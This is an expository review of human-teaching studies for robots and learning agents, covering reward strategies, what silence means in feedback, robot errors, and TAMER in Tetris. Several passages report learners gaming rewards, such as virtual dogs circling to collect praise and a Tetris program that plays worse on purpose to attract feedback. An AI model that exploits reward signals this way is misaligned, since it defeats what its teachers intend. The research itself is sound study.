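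The original scale mixed incentives (shocks and biscuits) with messages (scolding and praise), which may have confused people. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half used a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used one with only words, from harsh scolding to strong praise. At least one loop appeared in the rewards of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

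The people in these experiments never saw a dog exploit their rewards. A teacher who did might quickly stop rewarding the intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues tested this in three further experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner did learn from the rewards. The learner was presented as a dog in two of them and, in the other, as a four-year-old boy who had to get to the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Each person taught one of six programs for ten "game days". Four maximised reward, and the other two used each reward as evidence about which policy the teacher wanted. One of these two began with 2,592 possible policies, all equally likely, and after each reward raised the probability of the policies that would explain it.

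All six programs generally learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at getting the two evidence-based programs to finish the task. The other four tended to keep circling to collect praise. In general, the better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people did at training it. A simulated teacher taught all six programs the task by punishing wrong steps and saving its reward for the door. Human teachers did not move towards this strategy. They showed no sign of cutting their praise for intermediate steps more when the learner was exploiting it, and in the first of the three experiments they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

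Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate and keep doing so when it fails. This looks like a mental model mismatch that experience does not correct, but the researchers did not ask the teachers what they thought the learner was doing. Some teachers may have understood the problem and not known how to solve it. The kitchen teachers did stop giving object rewards when these seemed to have no effect. But the dog's teachers could see that praise for walking along the path kept the dog there, so they had less reason to suspect that the same praise was keeping it out of the house.

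### What teachers mean by silence

If rewards are messages, a teacher who gives no feedback may also be communicating something. COACH ignores silence, which is safe but can waste information. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) tried to recover that information in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*.

In their game, a virtual dog stands in the middle of the screen and a rat approaches from one of twelve points around the edge. The dog runs towards one of the four sides and chases the rat away if it chooses the correct one. The teacher can reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions by how often the teacher responded to correct and wrong moves. A balanced teacher responds to each more than half the time. A reward-focused teacher usually rewards correct moves and ignores wrong ones, so no response means the move was wrong. A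 punishment-focused teacher usually punishes wrong moves and ignores correct ones, so no response means the move was correct. An inactive teacher rarely responds to either.

A program cannot assume that silence means the same thing from every teacher, because teachers use different strategies. Volunteers, some of them recruited from online dog-training groups, were reward-focused in 125 sessions, balanced in 93, punishment-focused in 6 and inactive in 3. Balanced teachers were far more common on Mechanical Turk than among the volunteers, and only 25 of 178 Mechanical Turk sessions with the dog were reward-focused. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused, which is how many dog trainers work.

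Loftin and colleagues describe a teacher with three probabilities. The teacher misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent after a move that seems right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right move, and εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one.

A reward-focused teacher with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 stays silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones. If a rat appears at a point the dog has never seen before, each of the four sides starts with a 25% chance of being right. Suppose the dog runs left and the teacher does nothing. The program multiplies the chance for left by 0.14 and the chance for each other side by 0.86, then rescales them to add up to 1. The chance that left was right drops from 25% to about 5%. With a punishment-focused teacher, for whom the 14% and 86%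 are reversed, the same silence would raise it to about 67%. With a balanced teacher, whose μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, it would stay at 25%.

The simpler of their two algorithms, SABL, makes this calculation with a strategy that the designer has to specify in advance. The other, I-SABL, infers the strategy from the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher has praised the dog several times for running left when the rat comes from the left, the program can be fairly sure what is right in that situation. It can then check what the teacher did when the dog got such a rat wrong. If the teacher mostly did nothing, silence probably means "no", and the program can use this where it has had no praise or punishment at all. For each situation, it chooses the action with the highest score:

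score = c × (praises − punishments) + b × silences

The weight c is positive. The weight b is negative if silence seems to mean "no", positive if it seems to mean "yes", and close to zero if it seems to mean nothing. Since b and the best guess about the policy depend on each other, the program recalculates each in turn until the policy stops changing.

In the first volunteer study, SABL configured for a balanced teacher learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that averaged feedback as numbers. In the second, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. More participants in the second study had experience with dogs and left wrong moves unanswered, and SABL could not learn from those moves with its balanced setting.

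Assuming the wrong teaching strategy can be worse than assuming none. In a larger grid world with a simulated punishment-focused teacher, SABL identified the right policy after an average of 51 steps if it assumed the correct strategy and 191 if it assumed a balanced one. If it assumed a reward-focused teacher, it failed in most runs, because it interpreted the teacher's silence after a correct action as a sign that the action was wrong. I-SABL, which began without knowing the strategy, needed 76 steps.

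Both algorithms assume that a teacher keeps to one strategy, and in the first volunteer study the strategy was the same in both halves of 85% of sessions. In another 7%, the teacher went from reward-focused to balanced, and so began to punish mistakes they had previously ignored. Some teachers attributed such changes to the dog's progress. One described rewarding every right move at first and only occasional ones as the dog improved, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Another forgave early mistakes because the dog was "new" to the task and punished them once it had "learned" what to do. For teachers like these, silence after a right move gradually comes to mean "as expected", and a program that still interprets it as "no" will count it as evidence against what it has already learned.

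### Why a reward falls

A teacher may give less praise for the same action because they now believe the learner knows it. Their standard may instead have risen, so that an action they once praised is now the minimum they expect, or they may be tired.

These explanations predict different rewards. If the teacher thinks the learner has mastered a step, the reward for it should fall to zero but not below, and return if the learner slips. If the teacher's standard is rising, a step that used to earn praise can end up earning punishment. If the teacher is tired, rewards should shrink even if the learner makes no progress, and the teacher has no reason to give more when the learner gets worse. The first two explanations overlap, because a teacher who raises the standard as the learner improves must first notice the improvement. A teacher can raise the standard without a mental model of the learner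 only by following a fixed timetable.

In a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, 37 people each trained one dog for eight game days. The researchers had scripted the dog to improve over the first five days and to walk the correct route perfectly on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop. Praise for correct steps declined from day 3 onwards but stayed positive, and the loop earned +0.67 on average, compared with +1.20 from the people who had judged unconnected moves. In 2019, Ho and colleagues reported a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog was perfect from day 5 to day 11. By day 12 the loop earned only +0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero, although its correct steps still earned about 0.43 each.

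After every game day, the teachers also rated how good the dog was at the task, so this is one of the few experiments that measured part of the mental model while it was changing. The ratings followed the dog's real ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the 2019 analysis of the first group. The teachers were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. The 2015 paper reports a correlation of 0.85 for these judgments, but the 2019 paper reports 0.44 for the same 37 people.

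So the teachers knew that the dog was getting better, and they praised it less. But they may have praised it less because they had been moving a slider for a long time, and the study had no comparison group whose dog failed to improve. Ho and colleagues also don't report whether the people who rated the dog most highly cut their praise most. Praise also declined over the seven days when the dog was perfect, perhaps because teachers gradually became surer that it had learned the route, or gradually became bored. The researchers made the dog worse again on day 13, but they analyzed the rewards only up to day 12. The later rewards could have helped to separate these explanations, because a tired teacher would have had no reason to become more generous when the dog got worse.

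The table sets out which explanations each design can exclude.

| Design | Changed mental model | Rising standard | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of rewards to Cobot over five months | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| One dog that improves over 8 or 13 days | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded, because time and ability rise together |
| The same detour after three different histories | Not excluded, because the histories changed what people believed | Excluded only if the standard follows a timetable | Excluded, because every group had trained for two runs |
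| Responses in the first and second halves of a session with the rat-chasing dog | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded only for teachers who began to punish more |

The detour experiment is the strongest evidence against fatigue as the cause of falling rewards, but it compared different people after a few minutes of training and did not track how any one person's rewards fell. It shows that a teacher's knowledge of the learner can change a reward, but it doesn't show that this happens over five months with a chat agent. Teachers in the experiment also gave negative rewards, which counts against the idea that people only withhold praise the learner no longer needs. A teacher who was only withholding praise would have left the slider at "Do Nothing".

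The February 2025 version of Metz and colleagues' framework allows for all of these influences. It describes each piece of feedback as depending on the states of the person, the interface and the learner, with the person's state including knowledge and exhaustion. The framework organises these possibilities but does not test them. To test them, researchers would need to give some teachers a learner that improves and others a learner that does not, ask the teachers regularly what they believe, and make the learner relapse at the end to see whether the teachers resume their praise.

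## Teachers of robots that make mistakes or never learn

Teachers respond to a learner's mistakes as well as its progress. If a robot keeps dropping things, its teacher may use a strategy they would not have chosen for a better learner. To find out how much of a strategy comes from the teacher rather than from the robot's behaviour, some researchers have fixed that behaviour in advance so that the teacher cannot change it.

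### Dishwasher pods in the salad

Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people six videos of a robot arm making a salad, each about 20 seconds long. The arm had to pick up a cup of the right ingredient and pour it into a bowl. It added lettuce correctly in one video and tomatoes in another. In the other four, it spilled onion outside the bowl, failed to close its gripper on the cup of tomatoes, poured from an empty cup, or added dishwasher pods.

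Every video came with the same request, "Please help the robot perform better". Participants marked the stretch of video they were responding to and sent between one and five messages about it. One group of 32 people had to either judge the robot as good or bad or pick an instruction from a short menu, such as "move to left" or "close gripper". Another 30 people typed whatever they liked.

| Change when the robot made a mistake | Buttons (32 people) | Free text (30 people) |
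|---|---|---|
| Marked a shorter stretch of video | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes, but weakly (p = 0.043) |
| Gave more information | Yes, more instructions and fewer judgements (p < 0.001) | Yes, more words (p < 0.001) |
| Spent more time | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.672) |

For time in the free-text group, the researchers calculated that the data were about five times as likely if mistakes made no difference as if they did, which is evidence of no effect rather than just a failure to find one. The p-values are only approximate, because the test assumes separate groups of people but everyone watched all six videos. Participants also rated the robot's performance after each video, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor). The four mistakes scored between 3.76 and 4.34, and the two correct runs scored 1.27 and 1.84. Because the four mistakes were rated so similarly, the experiment is a better test of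 failure versus success than of small versus large mistakes.

Much of the change follows from what the videos show. A teacher can mark the moment of a spill, but a correct run has no obvious moment to mark and little to give instructions about. A teacher who always followed the rule "point to what went wrong and say how to fix it" would produce most of the results in the table without forming any view of the robot.

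The responses to the dishwasher pods are harder to explain this way. People rated this mistake the worst, yet they responded to it with a plain "bad" more often than to the other mistakes. One participant, who otherwise liked to give clear instructions about the robot's hand, explained that the pods were "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". This person had worked out what the robot lacked and chosen a message to fit, so here a mental model did affect the teaching. The menu also affected the choice, because it offered no way to say that dishwasher pods are not food.

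Some people seem to have typed things out of habit. When the robot missed the tomatoes, a few encouraged it, and one wrote "you'll get it next time". But the robot was a recording that couldn't learn from what they typed, and the videos came in a shuffled order that showed no progress. Huang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to teaching in person, where the robot may improve and the teacher may then see its mistakes differently.

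### What failure does to the teacher's beliefs

A failing robot can also change what teachers think of themselves. In *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers for Learning from Demonstration Tasks*, Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021) asked people to teach a robot three tasks. Each person used one of three methods: guiding the robot's body by hand, steering it remotely, or performing the movement while a motion-capture system recorded it. The researchers had programmed the robot beforehand to succeed or fail.

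Teachers whose robot failed trusted it less (p < 0.001), trusted themselves less (p = 0.004), and expected other people to trust them less (p < 0.001). They also thought they had performed worse, and they found the task harder. None of this was justified, because the quality of their teaching had no influence on the outcome.

This matters for reward strategies because a teacher who blames the robot might give up on it or simplify the task, while one who blames themselves might try a different way of teaching. Hedlund and colleagues report effects on trust, impressions and difficulty, which show that teachers' beliefs changed but not which of these things they do next. The same is true of *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, a University of Waterloo thesis in which 139 people experienced teaching trainee robots. Large errors reduced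 trust in the robot more than small ones, but even a small error could reduce it significantly.

Two other experiments connect a robot's record to how people teach it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people supervised a robot that picked up objects and put them elsewhere, and corrected it when they saw fit. They were more sensitive to poor behaviour when the robot was highly competent. This would fit with people judging a robot against its usual standard. The virtual dog experiment did not show the same pattern, as people did not give the harshest punishment for a good dog's lapse. People may expect more when supervising a working robot than when training a dog that is still learning.

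Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that people switch between instructing a robot and evaluating it based on its recent performance, its overall progress and changes in their trust in it. Other 2023 work by the same pair, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that people instructed an artificial agent less often as it made fewer inappropriate responses. In both cases, mistakes led people to instruct more. But trust and performance tend to rise together, so it is hard to say whether people instruct less because they trust the robot more or because they have less to correct.

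### Teaching a robot that cannot learn

People also adapt to a robot that learns nothing. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, seated 59 adults with no experience of robots across a table from a full-size humanoid and asked them to teach it eight everyday actions. They later excluded one participant who had neglected the instructions. The movement itself mattered in four of the actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge, while only the end position mattered in the other four, such as hanging up a phone.

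The researchers told participants that the robot would try to copy their movements. For half the actions, the robot copied the object's whole path, and for the other half it moved the object in a straight line to where the teacher had put it down. Teachers could repeat a demonstration as often as they liked, but the robot always responded to a given action the same way.

Teachers showed an action 2.64 times on average when the robot took the straight line and 1.56 times when it copied their path. They gave the most demonstrations, 2.99 on average, when the robot took the straight line in an action whose movement mattered, such as wiping the window. The researchers had considered the straight line correct for actions like hanging up the phone, but teachers still gave about 2.3 demonstrations when the robot took it, compared with 1.6 when it copied them exactly. Teachers seem to have taken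 exact copying as the better sign of understanding, whatever the task.

The demonstrations changed in form as well as number. In an analysis of the first action each person taught, teachers simplified their second demonstration if the robot had got the first one wrong, and emphasised the important parts if it had got it at least partly right. This robot could not use either change, though a human pupil might well benefit from both.

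Even before the robot in this experiment had attempted an action, teachers took longer over actions in which the movement mattered (9.81 seconds on average, compared with 6.58) and made faster, larger and rounder movements. They were apparently emphasising what they knew to be important, although the actions themselves explain part of the difference, since cleaning a window takes longer than hanging up a phone.

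But even in a first demonstration, teachers were partly responding to the learner. They moved the object at 0.24 metres per second when the robot's gaze followed it, and at 0.32 when the robot stared at a fixed point. When the gaze moved at random among relevant places, the speed was in between and did not differ significantly from either. Teachers may therefore have slowed down for a robot that seemed aware of the situation, whether or not it seemed to understand.

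So people can change how they teach even when the robot learns nothing. An experimenter who sees teachers repeat, simplify or slow down cannot conclude that the robot is learning, or that these changes would help a robot that could learn.

### When a robot updates, and when its teacher can tell

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) places robots on a scale with four main levels of coupling, meaning how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching.

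| Level | When the robot updates what it knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Never | A warehouse robot keeps its fixed navigation program while a colleague corrects its position |
| Singular coupling | Once, after the teaching is over | A robot trains on a complete set of demonstrations after the session |
| Iterative coupling | After each episode or milestone | A robot pauses to update after each hallway it crosses |
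| Step coupling | Continuously | A robot updates at every moment of the interaction |

Many robots combine levels, which Dallas and colleagues call hybrid coupling. For example, a robot might adjust its grip from moment to moment but revise its map of the building only at the end of the day.

To try out the scale, they went through the 195 works cited in a 2026 overview of interactive robot learning. They kept the 20 in which a robot and a person interacted, the robot learned in some way, and the person influenced what the robot did. They placed each of the 20 on the scale twice, once by when the robot actually updated and once by what the teacher could perceive.

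None of the 20 had true step coupling. To the teacher, the robot of Vollmer and colleagues seemed closest because its gaze gave the impression of continuous learning, but it belonged at the bottom of the scale. Dallas and colleagues found the same kind of illusion in a 2008 study of parents' demonstrations and a 2024 study inspired by dog training. Across the three studies, people modified their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for robots whose behaviour was fixed. The teachers put in more and more effort, but it had no effect on what the robots did later.

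This finding rests on only three studies, and Dallas and colleagues say they did not attempt a systematic review. Because the studies used different robots and tasks, they cannot show how much people adapt to a fixed robot compared with one that learns. They do show that teachers can adapt to a robot that doesn't learn, and that signs of attention and response from the robot can be enough for this to happen.

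A real learner can mislead its teacher too, because its behaviour does not change with every update. Researchers can trace the updates inside the program, but the teacher can't see them until the robot visibly does something different. Suppose the imaginary robot usually nudges the cup, which has a Q-value that stays at 0.6, and only occasionally tries picking it up. Each time it picks up the cup, the teacher sends a reward of 1 and the run ends. With a learning rate of 0.3, the Q-value of picking up the cup rises from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.51, then to 0.657, so the robot keeps favouring the nudge until after the third reward.

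After each of its first two updates, the robot goes back to nudging because 0.6 is still the highest value at the table, so the teacher sees no progress. After the third, it picks up the cup almost every time. The teacher sees only this one change and may credit it to the last reward, or to something they happened to do differently on that run. They might also have given up after the second reward, when one more would have led the robot to pick up the cup.

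Teachers can just as easily make the opposite error. The robot's first attempt to pick up the cup was a random trial, made before any reward for it, but the teacher could mistake it for the result of an earlier lesson. The gap between what the teacher believes and what the robot has learned is wider with singular coupling, because every demonstration comes before the first update. The teacher can't tell which demonstrations the robot still needs, and Dallas and colleagues report that people in this position tend to repeat themselves.

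A false appearance of learning can help. In a 2023 experiment by Hou and colleagues, which Dallas and colleagues review, the robot learned only after all the demonstrations were over, but for some participants it moved to a new position between them. To these participants, the robot seemed to be learning as it went. They considered it more important to vary their demonstrations, they did vary them more, and the robot performed better. The benefit probably came from the new starting positions themselves, which would have varied the demonstrations even if the teacher had known when the robot learned.

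### Watching a robot learn without being able to help

If a robot's behaviour strongly shapes how people teach it, one way to look for the teacher's own approach is to remove the interaction. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, recruited 35 people online, excluded one for inattentive answers, and showed recordings of two learning robots to the other 34. One robot, a cleaner that used Q-learning, had to find two patches of dirt on a grid of 64 squares, avoid the vases and leave by the exit. The other, a robot arm, had to push a box of medication across a table towards a patient.

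Both robots really had learned, the cleaner over 10,000 episodes and the arm over 100,000 steps. The researchers made a video of each robot from regular points in its training and cut it into early, middle and late parts. After each part, they asked participants to describe in their own words how they would help the robot improve if they could step in. The 34 participants each gave six answers, for a total of 204.

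Hilpert and colleagues sorted the content of these answers into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies, whose initials give their framework its name, TOSS.

| Part | What it covers | Kinds found in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The behaviour that prompts the teacher to step in | Persistent or occasional; judged against the robot's own progress or against the task; welcome or unwelcome |
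| Objective | What the teacher wants to achieve | Better movement; a completed task or part of one; knowledge of the surroundings or the goal |
| Signal | How the teacher communicates | Praise or blame; correction; demonstration; information; deliberate silence |
| Strategy | The teacher's overall approach | Coaching the robot; re-engineering it; changing the task; leaving it to explore; supervising a robot that has mastered the task |

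One participant, for example, would have encouraged the arm to make shorter, more precise movements because it "sometimes moved dramatically horizontally". The trigger is an occasional movement that the person considers unsuitable for the task. The objective is precision, the signal is a correction and the strategy is coaching. Not every answer had all four parts. Someone who wanted fewer vases in the room was changing the task, so they didn't need to send the robot a signal.

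Some triggers were relative, meaning that people judged the robot against its own past or expected future, as in policy-dependent feedback. For example, one participant, who had no reward button to press, noted that the arm's aim had "improved a lot". Other answers showed a mental model mismatch. Several people wanted to tell the cleaning robot where the dirt and the vases were, or to give it a map, but it learned by adjusting a table of Q-values and could not understand such advice or use a map.

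The answers also varied with the phase of training. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that people's objectives may have moved from mastering part of the task to completing all of it as the robots improved. They also suggest that teachers coach a robot until it seems to have reached its limit, then try changing its surroundings or its design. They chart the answers for each phase but report no statistical test of these shifts. One researcher did the main coding, which colleagues reviewed at length. Each person also answered the same question three times about the same robot, and one participant said "I have reached the end of my wisdom". Someone who had already recommended smaller movements may therefore have proposed a new sensor because they had run out of other advice.

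### Compensation or ordinary teaching

Hilpert and colleagues argue that teachers in interactive studies keep having to make up for the robot's flaws, so researchers record a "Reactive Mask" instead of the way people would naturally teach. Their design removes the interaction, which they hope will let them observe that natural teaching.

The kitchen game supports this up to a point. Sophie's teachers began by attaching rewards to objects, which came naturally to many of them, and stopped when it seemed to have no effect. A researcher who looked only at the last quarter of training would have missed what they first wanted to communicate. The interface can also hide what teachers would like to do. A teacher who has only a reward slider can't add a sensor or remove a vase, so researchers running the slider experiments couldn't have identified the teachers who would have acted as engineers or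 designers.

However, the salad experiment of 2024, the main evidence that Hilpert and colleagues cite for compensation, was not interactive either. Its participants also watched recordings, and the robot never responded to their messages. They could react to its mistakes, but they could not discover that it misunderstood them and adjust their teaching to compensate. The same is true of the people who watched the cleaning robot. Without interaction, teachers cannot respond to the results of their teaching, but they still respond to the robot's faults, and many of the triggers in the TOSS study are faults.

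There is also evidence that interaction changes teachers less than the claim implies. People who trained virtual dogs kept praising intermediate steps even when the dogs exploited this praise by walking in circles. If interaction forced people to compensate, these teachers should have changed their approach when they saw it failing.

The TOSS answers have their own weakness, because participants only said what they would do. It is easy to propose a gripper, a map or a better learning algorithm on a questionnaire, but a person with an actual robot and half an hour to spare might just press the button. Participants also never saw what their teaching would have achieved. Someone who writes that they would show the arm how to push the box never finds out whether it would copy the wrong part of the movement, so they have no chance to simplify a second demonstration, as the teachers of the humanoid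 robot did when the first failed. A human teacher who tries a simpler example after watching a pupil fail is compensating for the pupil's difficulty, and few people would call that unnatural.

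## Tetris teachers who were shown the learner's score or uncertainty

Experimenters can test how much teachers respond to their beliefs about a learner by keeping the learning program the same and changing only what people see or hear about it. Researchers did this several times between 2012 and 2015 with programs that learned by a method called TAMER, mostly in the computer game Tetris. Pieces of different shapes fall one at a time onto a stack, a full row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top.

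### How TAMER uses a reward

Knox and Stone (2008) proposed Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement in *TAMER*. The program predicts the reward its teacher would give for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike a Q-learner, it does not add up the rewards it expects later. Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that it doesn't need to, because a person who judges a move has already thought about its consequences. For example, a Tetris teacher punishes a move that covers a gap because the gap will cause trouble later.

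In Tetris, an action is the final position of a piece. The program describes each possible position by a list of features, such as how much it would change the height of a column or the number of holes (empty squares with blocks above them). It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to predict the reward.

Suppose the only feature is the number of new holes, and its weight starts at 0. The program places a piece that makes two holes, and the teacher sends −1. The program had predicted 0, so the error is −1. It multiplies the error by the feature and by a step size, say 0.1, and adds the result to the weight, which becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. It now predicts −0.4 for any placement that makes two holes, on any board. The Q-learner in the kitchen game, by contrast, corrected a single entry in its table and could use the correction only when it returned to the same state.

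This makes TAMER fast. In the 2009 experiment, nine people trained Tetris learners that cleared an average of 66 lines by the third game. The best programs of the time that learned without a teacher had learned nothing after 500 games, though they eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

If the teacher does not press a key, TAMER changes nothing, since the teacher may be satisfied or may have looked away. In faster tasks, it has to work out which action a reward refers to. Knox and Stone's second task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each action lasted only about 0.15 seconds, so TAMER spread each reward evenly over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

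TAMER also avoids the problem faced by the imaginary robot whose teacher rewarded it for driving to the table. At the table, picking up the cup has a predicted reward of 1 and rolling back has a predicted reward of 0, so the robot picks up the cup. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) used a 30-square maze to test how far ahead a learner should look. For 86.6% of trainers, the rewards they gave around a loop of moves had a positive total. Learners did best when they heavily discounted future reward, and their performance fell sharply as the discount factor approached 1.

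But a learner that considers only immediate reward learns what to do on each square, not where it is supposed to end up. The teacher has to judge every kind of step, and the learner can't find a detour if something blocks its path. Knox and Stone got a far-sighted learner (γ = 0.99) to work by sending it back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. If the cup robot went back to its starting point after each pick-up, fetching the cup repeatedly would earn 1 at every step, while shuttling would earn 1 at every other step.

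### When teachers stop giving feedback

Most of the Tetris teachers in 2009 stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. They said they stopped because they did not think they could train the learner to play any better, although people may find it easier to say this than to admit they are bored.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues write in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that teachers in previous research typically gave a lot of feedback early in training and very little afterwards. Sophie's teachers in the kitchen game gave more and more feedback, at least for the first three quarters of a session. The difference may be because a TAMER learner improves within minutes and then levels off, whereas Sophie's teachers had to wait to see any progress.

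In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) suspected that people who know they are teaching make less effort once the learner seems good enough. If so, people who thought they were only reviewing a recording might give more feedback and produce a better learner. The researchers also thought it possible that people who knew they were teaching would pay more attention. They told 27 students at the University of Texas at Austin that the Tetris learner was learning from their feedback, and asked another 30 to critique what they were told was a recording. Both groups were actually training a live TAMER program.

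Over 720 placements, the two groups did not differ detectably in how often they gave feedback or how well their learners played. For both measures, the data were more than four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The instructions may have contributed to this result, because they told people to press a key if the learner had made a good or bad move, which left little room to give less feedback. Feedback was frequent in both groups. Knox and colleagues changed the wording to "If you feel it is necessary" for their next experiment.

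Both groups gave more praise than punishment. The people who thought they were watching a recording had no learner to encourage, so encouragement probably doesn't fully explain the imbalance. The learner may have made more good moves than bad ones.

### A learner that plays worse when its teacher goes quiet

In the second experiment in the same paper, Knox and colleagues tested whether a program could get more feedback by playing badly whenever its teacher responded less, much as children who misbehave often get more attention from their teachers.

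The program calculated the teacher's recent feedback rate from two running totals, dividing the first by the second. After each placement, it multiplied both totals by 0.2, then added 1 to the second and, only if the teacher had responded, 1 to the first. A single missed response lowered the rate sharply but briefly. For a teacher who always responds, both totals settle at 1.25, so the rate is 1. If this teacher doesn't respond to one placement, the first total drops to 0.25 and the rate to 0.2. A response to the next placement raises the rate to 0.84.

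The program ranked the possible placements by predicted reward, then chose at random among the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. It was generally more likely to choose a bad one when the feedback rate was lower. Thirty people trained this learner. Another 30 trained one that followed the feedback record of a matched person in the first group, so it chose bad placements just as often but not in response to its own teacher. The remaining 19 trained an ordinary learner that always made its best move.

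Across all 79 people, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The ordinary learners ended up playing better than those that reacted to their teacher (p = 0.015) and those that followed somebody else's record (p = 0.024). Because the researchers tested every learner on its best moves, the bad moves did not lower these scores directly; the misbehaving learners had learned to play less well.

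Knox and colleagues found an increase in feedback only when they narrowed the analysis to 36 people whose learners had become fairly good. They reasoned that deliberate mistakes mean little when a learner's best moves are also poor. In this subset, teachers whose learner reacted to them gave the most feedback, but the difference from the ordinary group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The subset contained 16 of the 19 people with ordinary learners but only 10 of the 30 whose learner reacted to them, partly because removing one member of a matched pair removed the other too. People who succeeded with a learner that made deliberate mistakes may have been unusually attentive to begin with.

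Knox and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the learners got worse. The first is that feedback on bad moves helps a program distinguish mediocre moves from terrible ones, but playing well requires distinguishing among the best few. Because all the program's predictions depend on the same weights, fitting the bad moves better can also make its predictions for good moves less accurate. The second is that misbehaviour frustrated the teachers and made their feedback less reliable. To separate the two, the researchers proposed keeping the moves from each session but replacing the teachers' feedback with rewards from one fixed rule. If the learners still did worse, the moves would be the cause.

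### A graph of scores and a graph of uncertainty

Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, added a bar graph above the Tetris board without changing how the learner played. They recruited 70 people online from more than ten countries and analysed the 51 who trained a learner properly. Participants could train as often as they liked for seven days. Sixteen saw no graph, 16 saw a graph of the lines the learner had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a graph of its uncertainty about each placement. The learning program used neither measure, so any effect on learning had to come through the teachers.

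Li, Hung and colleagues had reported the same experiment in 2013, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, and had given the increases as percentages. An increase of 390% means almost five times as much.

| Average per teacher | No graph (16 people) | Score graph (16) | Uncertainty graph (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | Baseline | +220% (p < 0.02) | +128% (p = 0.05) |
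| Placements during training | Baseline | +565% (p < 0.01) | +274% (p = 0.076) |
| Presses of a feedback key | Baseline | +165% (p = 0.03) | +390% (p < 0.02) |
| Lines per game cleared by the final learner | 926.5 | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

The p-values come from one-tailed tests comparing each group with the people who saw no graph. Both graphs clearly led people to give more feedback. Neither had a statistically significant effect on the learners' final scores, although the average was about a third higher with the score graph and 30% lower with the uncertainty graph. The 2015 paper concludes that the score graph improved performance, but these figures can't support that. Scores in this task vary so much that, with 16 to 19 people in a group, a few very good or very bad learners can shift an average by hundreds of lines. Late in training in Knox and colleagues' second experiment,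 for example, 23 of the 79 learners cleared at most one line per game and 47 cleared more than 100.

The groups also gave feedback at different rates, roughly estimated here by dividing the average number of key presses by the average number of placements. Per placement, people with the score graph pressed a key about 0.4 times as often as people without a graph, while those with the uncertainty graph pressed about 1.3 times as often. So both graphs kept people watching for longer, but only the uncertainty graph made them press more often per placement.

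Much of the extra feedback came too late to help. The learners improved only during roughly the first 600 placements. Everybody without a graph had stopped teaching by placement 2,800, but the most persistent person continued to about 20,000. People with the uncertainty graph kept giving a lot of feedback long after the learner had stopped improving. This can explain why five times as much feedback failed to help, but not why the average score fell.

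### Why a displayed number can attract feedback

The uncertainty graph showed how far the current board was from boards on which the teacher had already given feedback, not whether the learner could choose a good move. The program multiplied the distances to the three nearest such boards by 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, and added the results. For distances of 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5.

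If the teacher now presses a key, the current board joins the set at a distance of 0, so the three nearest distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. It falls by the same amount whether the teacher praises or punishes the move, and whether or not they are right. A teacher who wants to help an uncertain learner can therefore press any key and see the uncertainty fall.

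A careless press can teach the program the wrong thing. In the example with a single feature, the program had learned a weight of −0.2 for each new hole. Suppose it makes another placement with two new holes, and the teacher has no opinion about the move but praises it to bring the bar down. The prediction was −0.4 and the reward is 1, so the error is 1.4. The weight rises by 0.1 × 1.4 × 2 = 0.28, to 0.08, and the program now chooses placements that make more holes. The real program had 46 features, so a single press would do less harm, but a mistake on one strange board would still affect its play on all the others.

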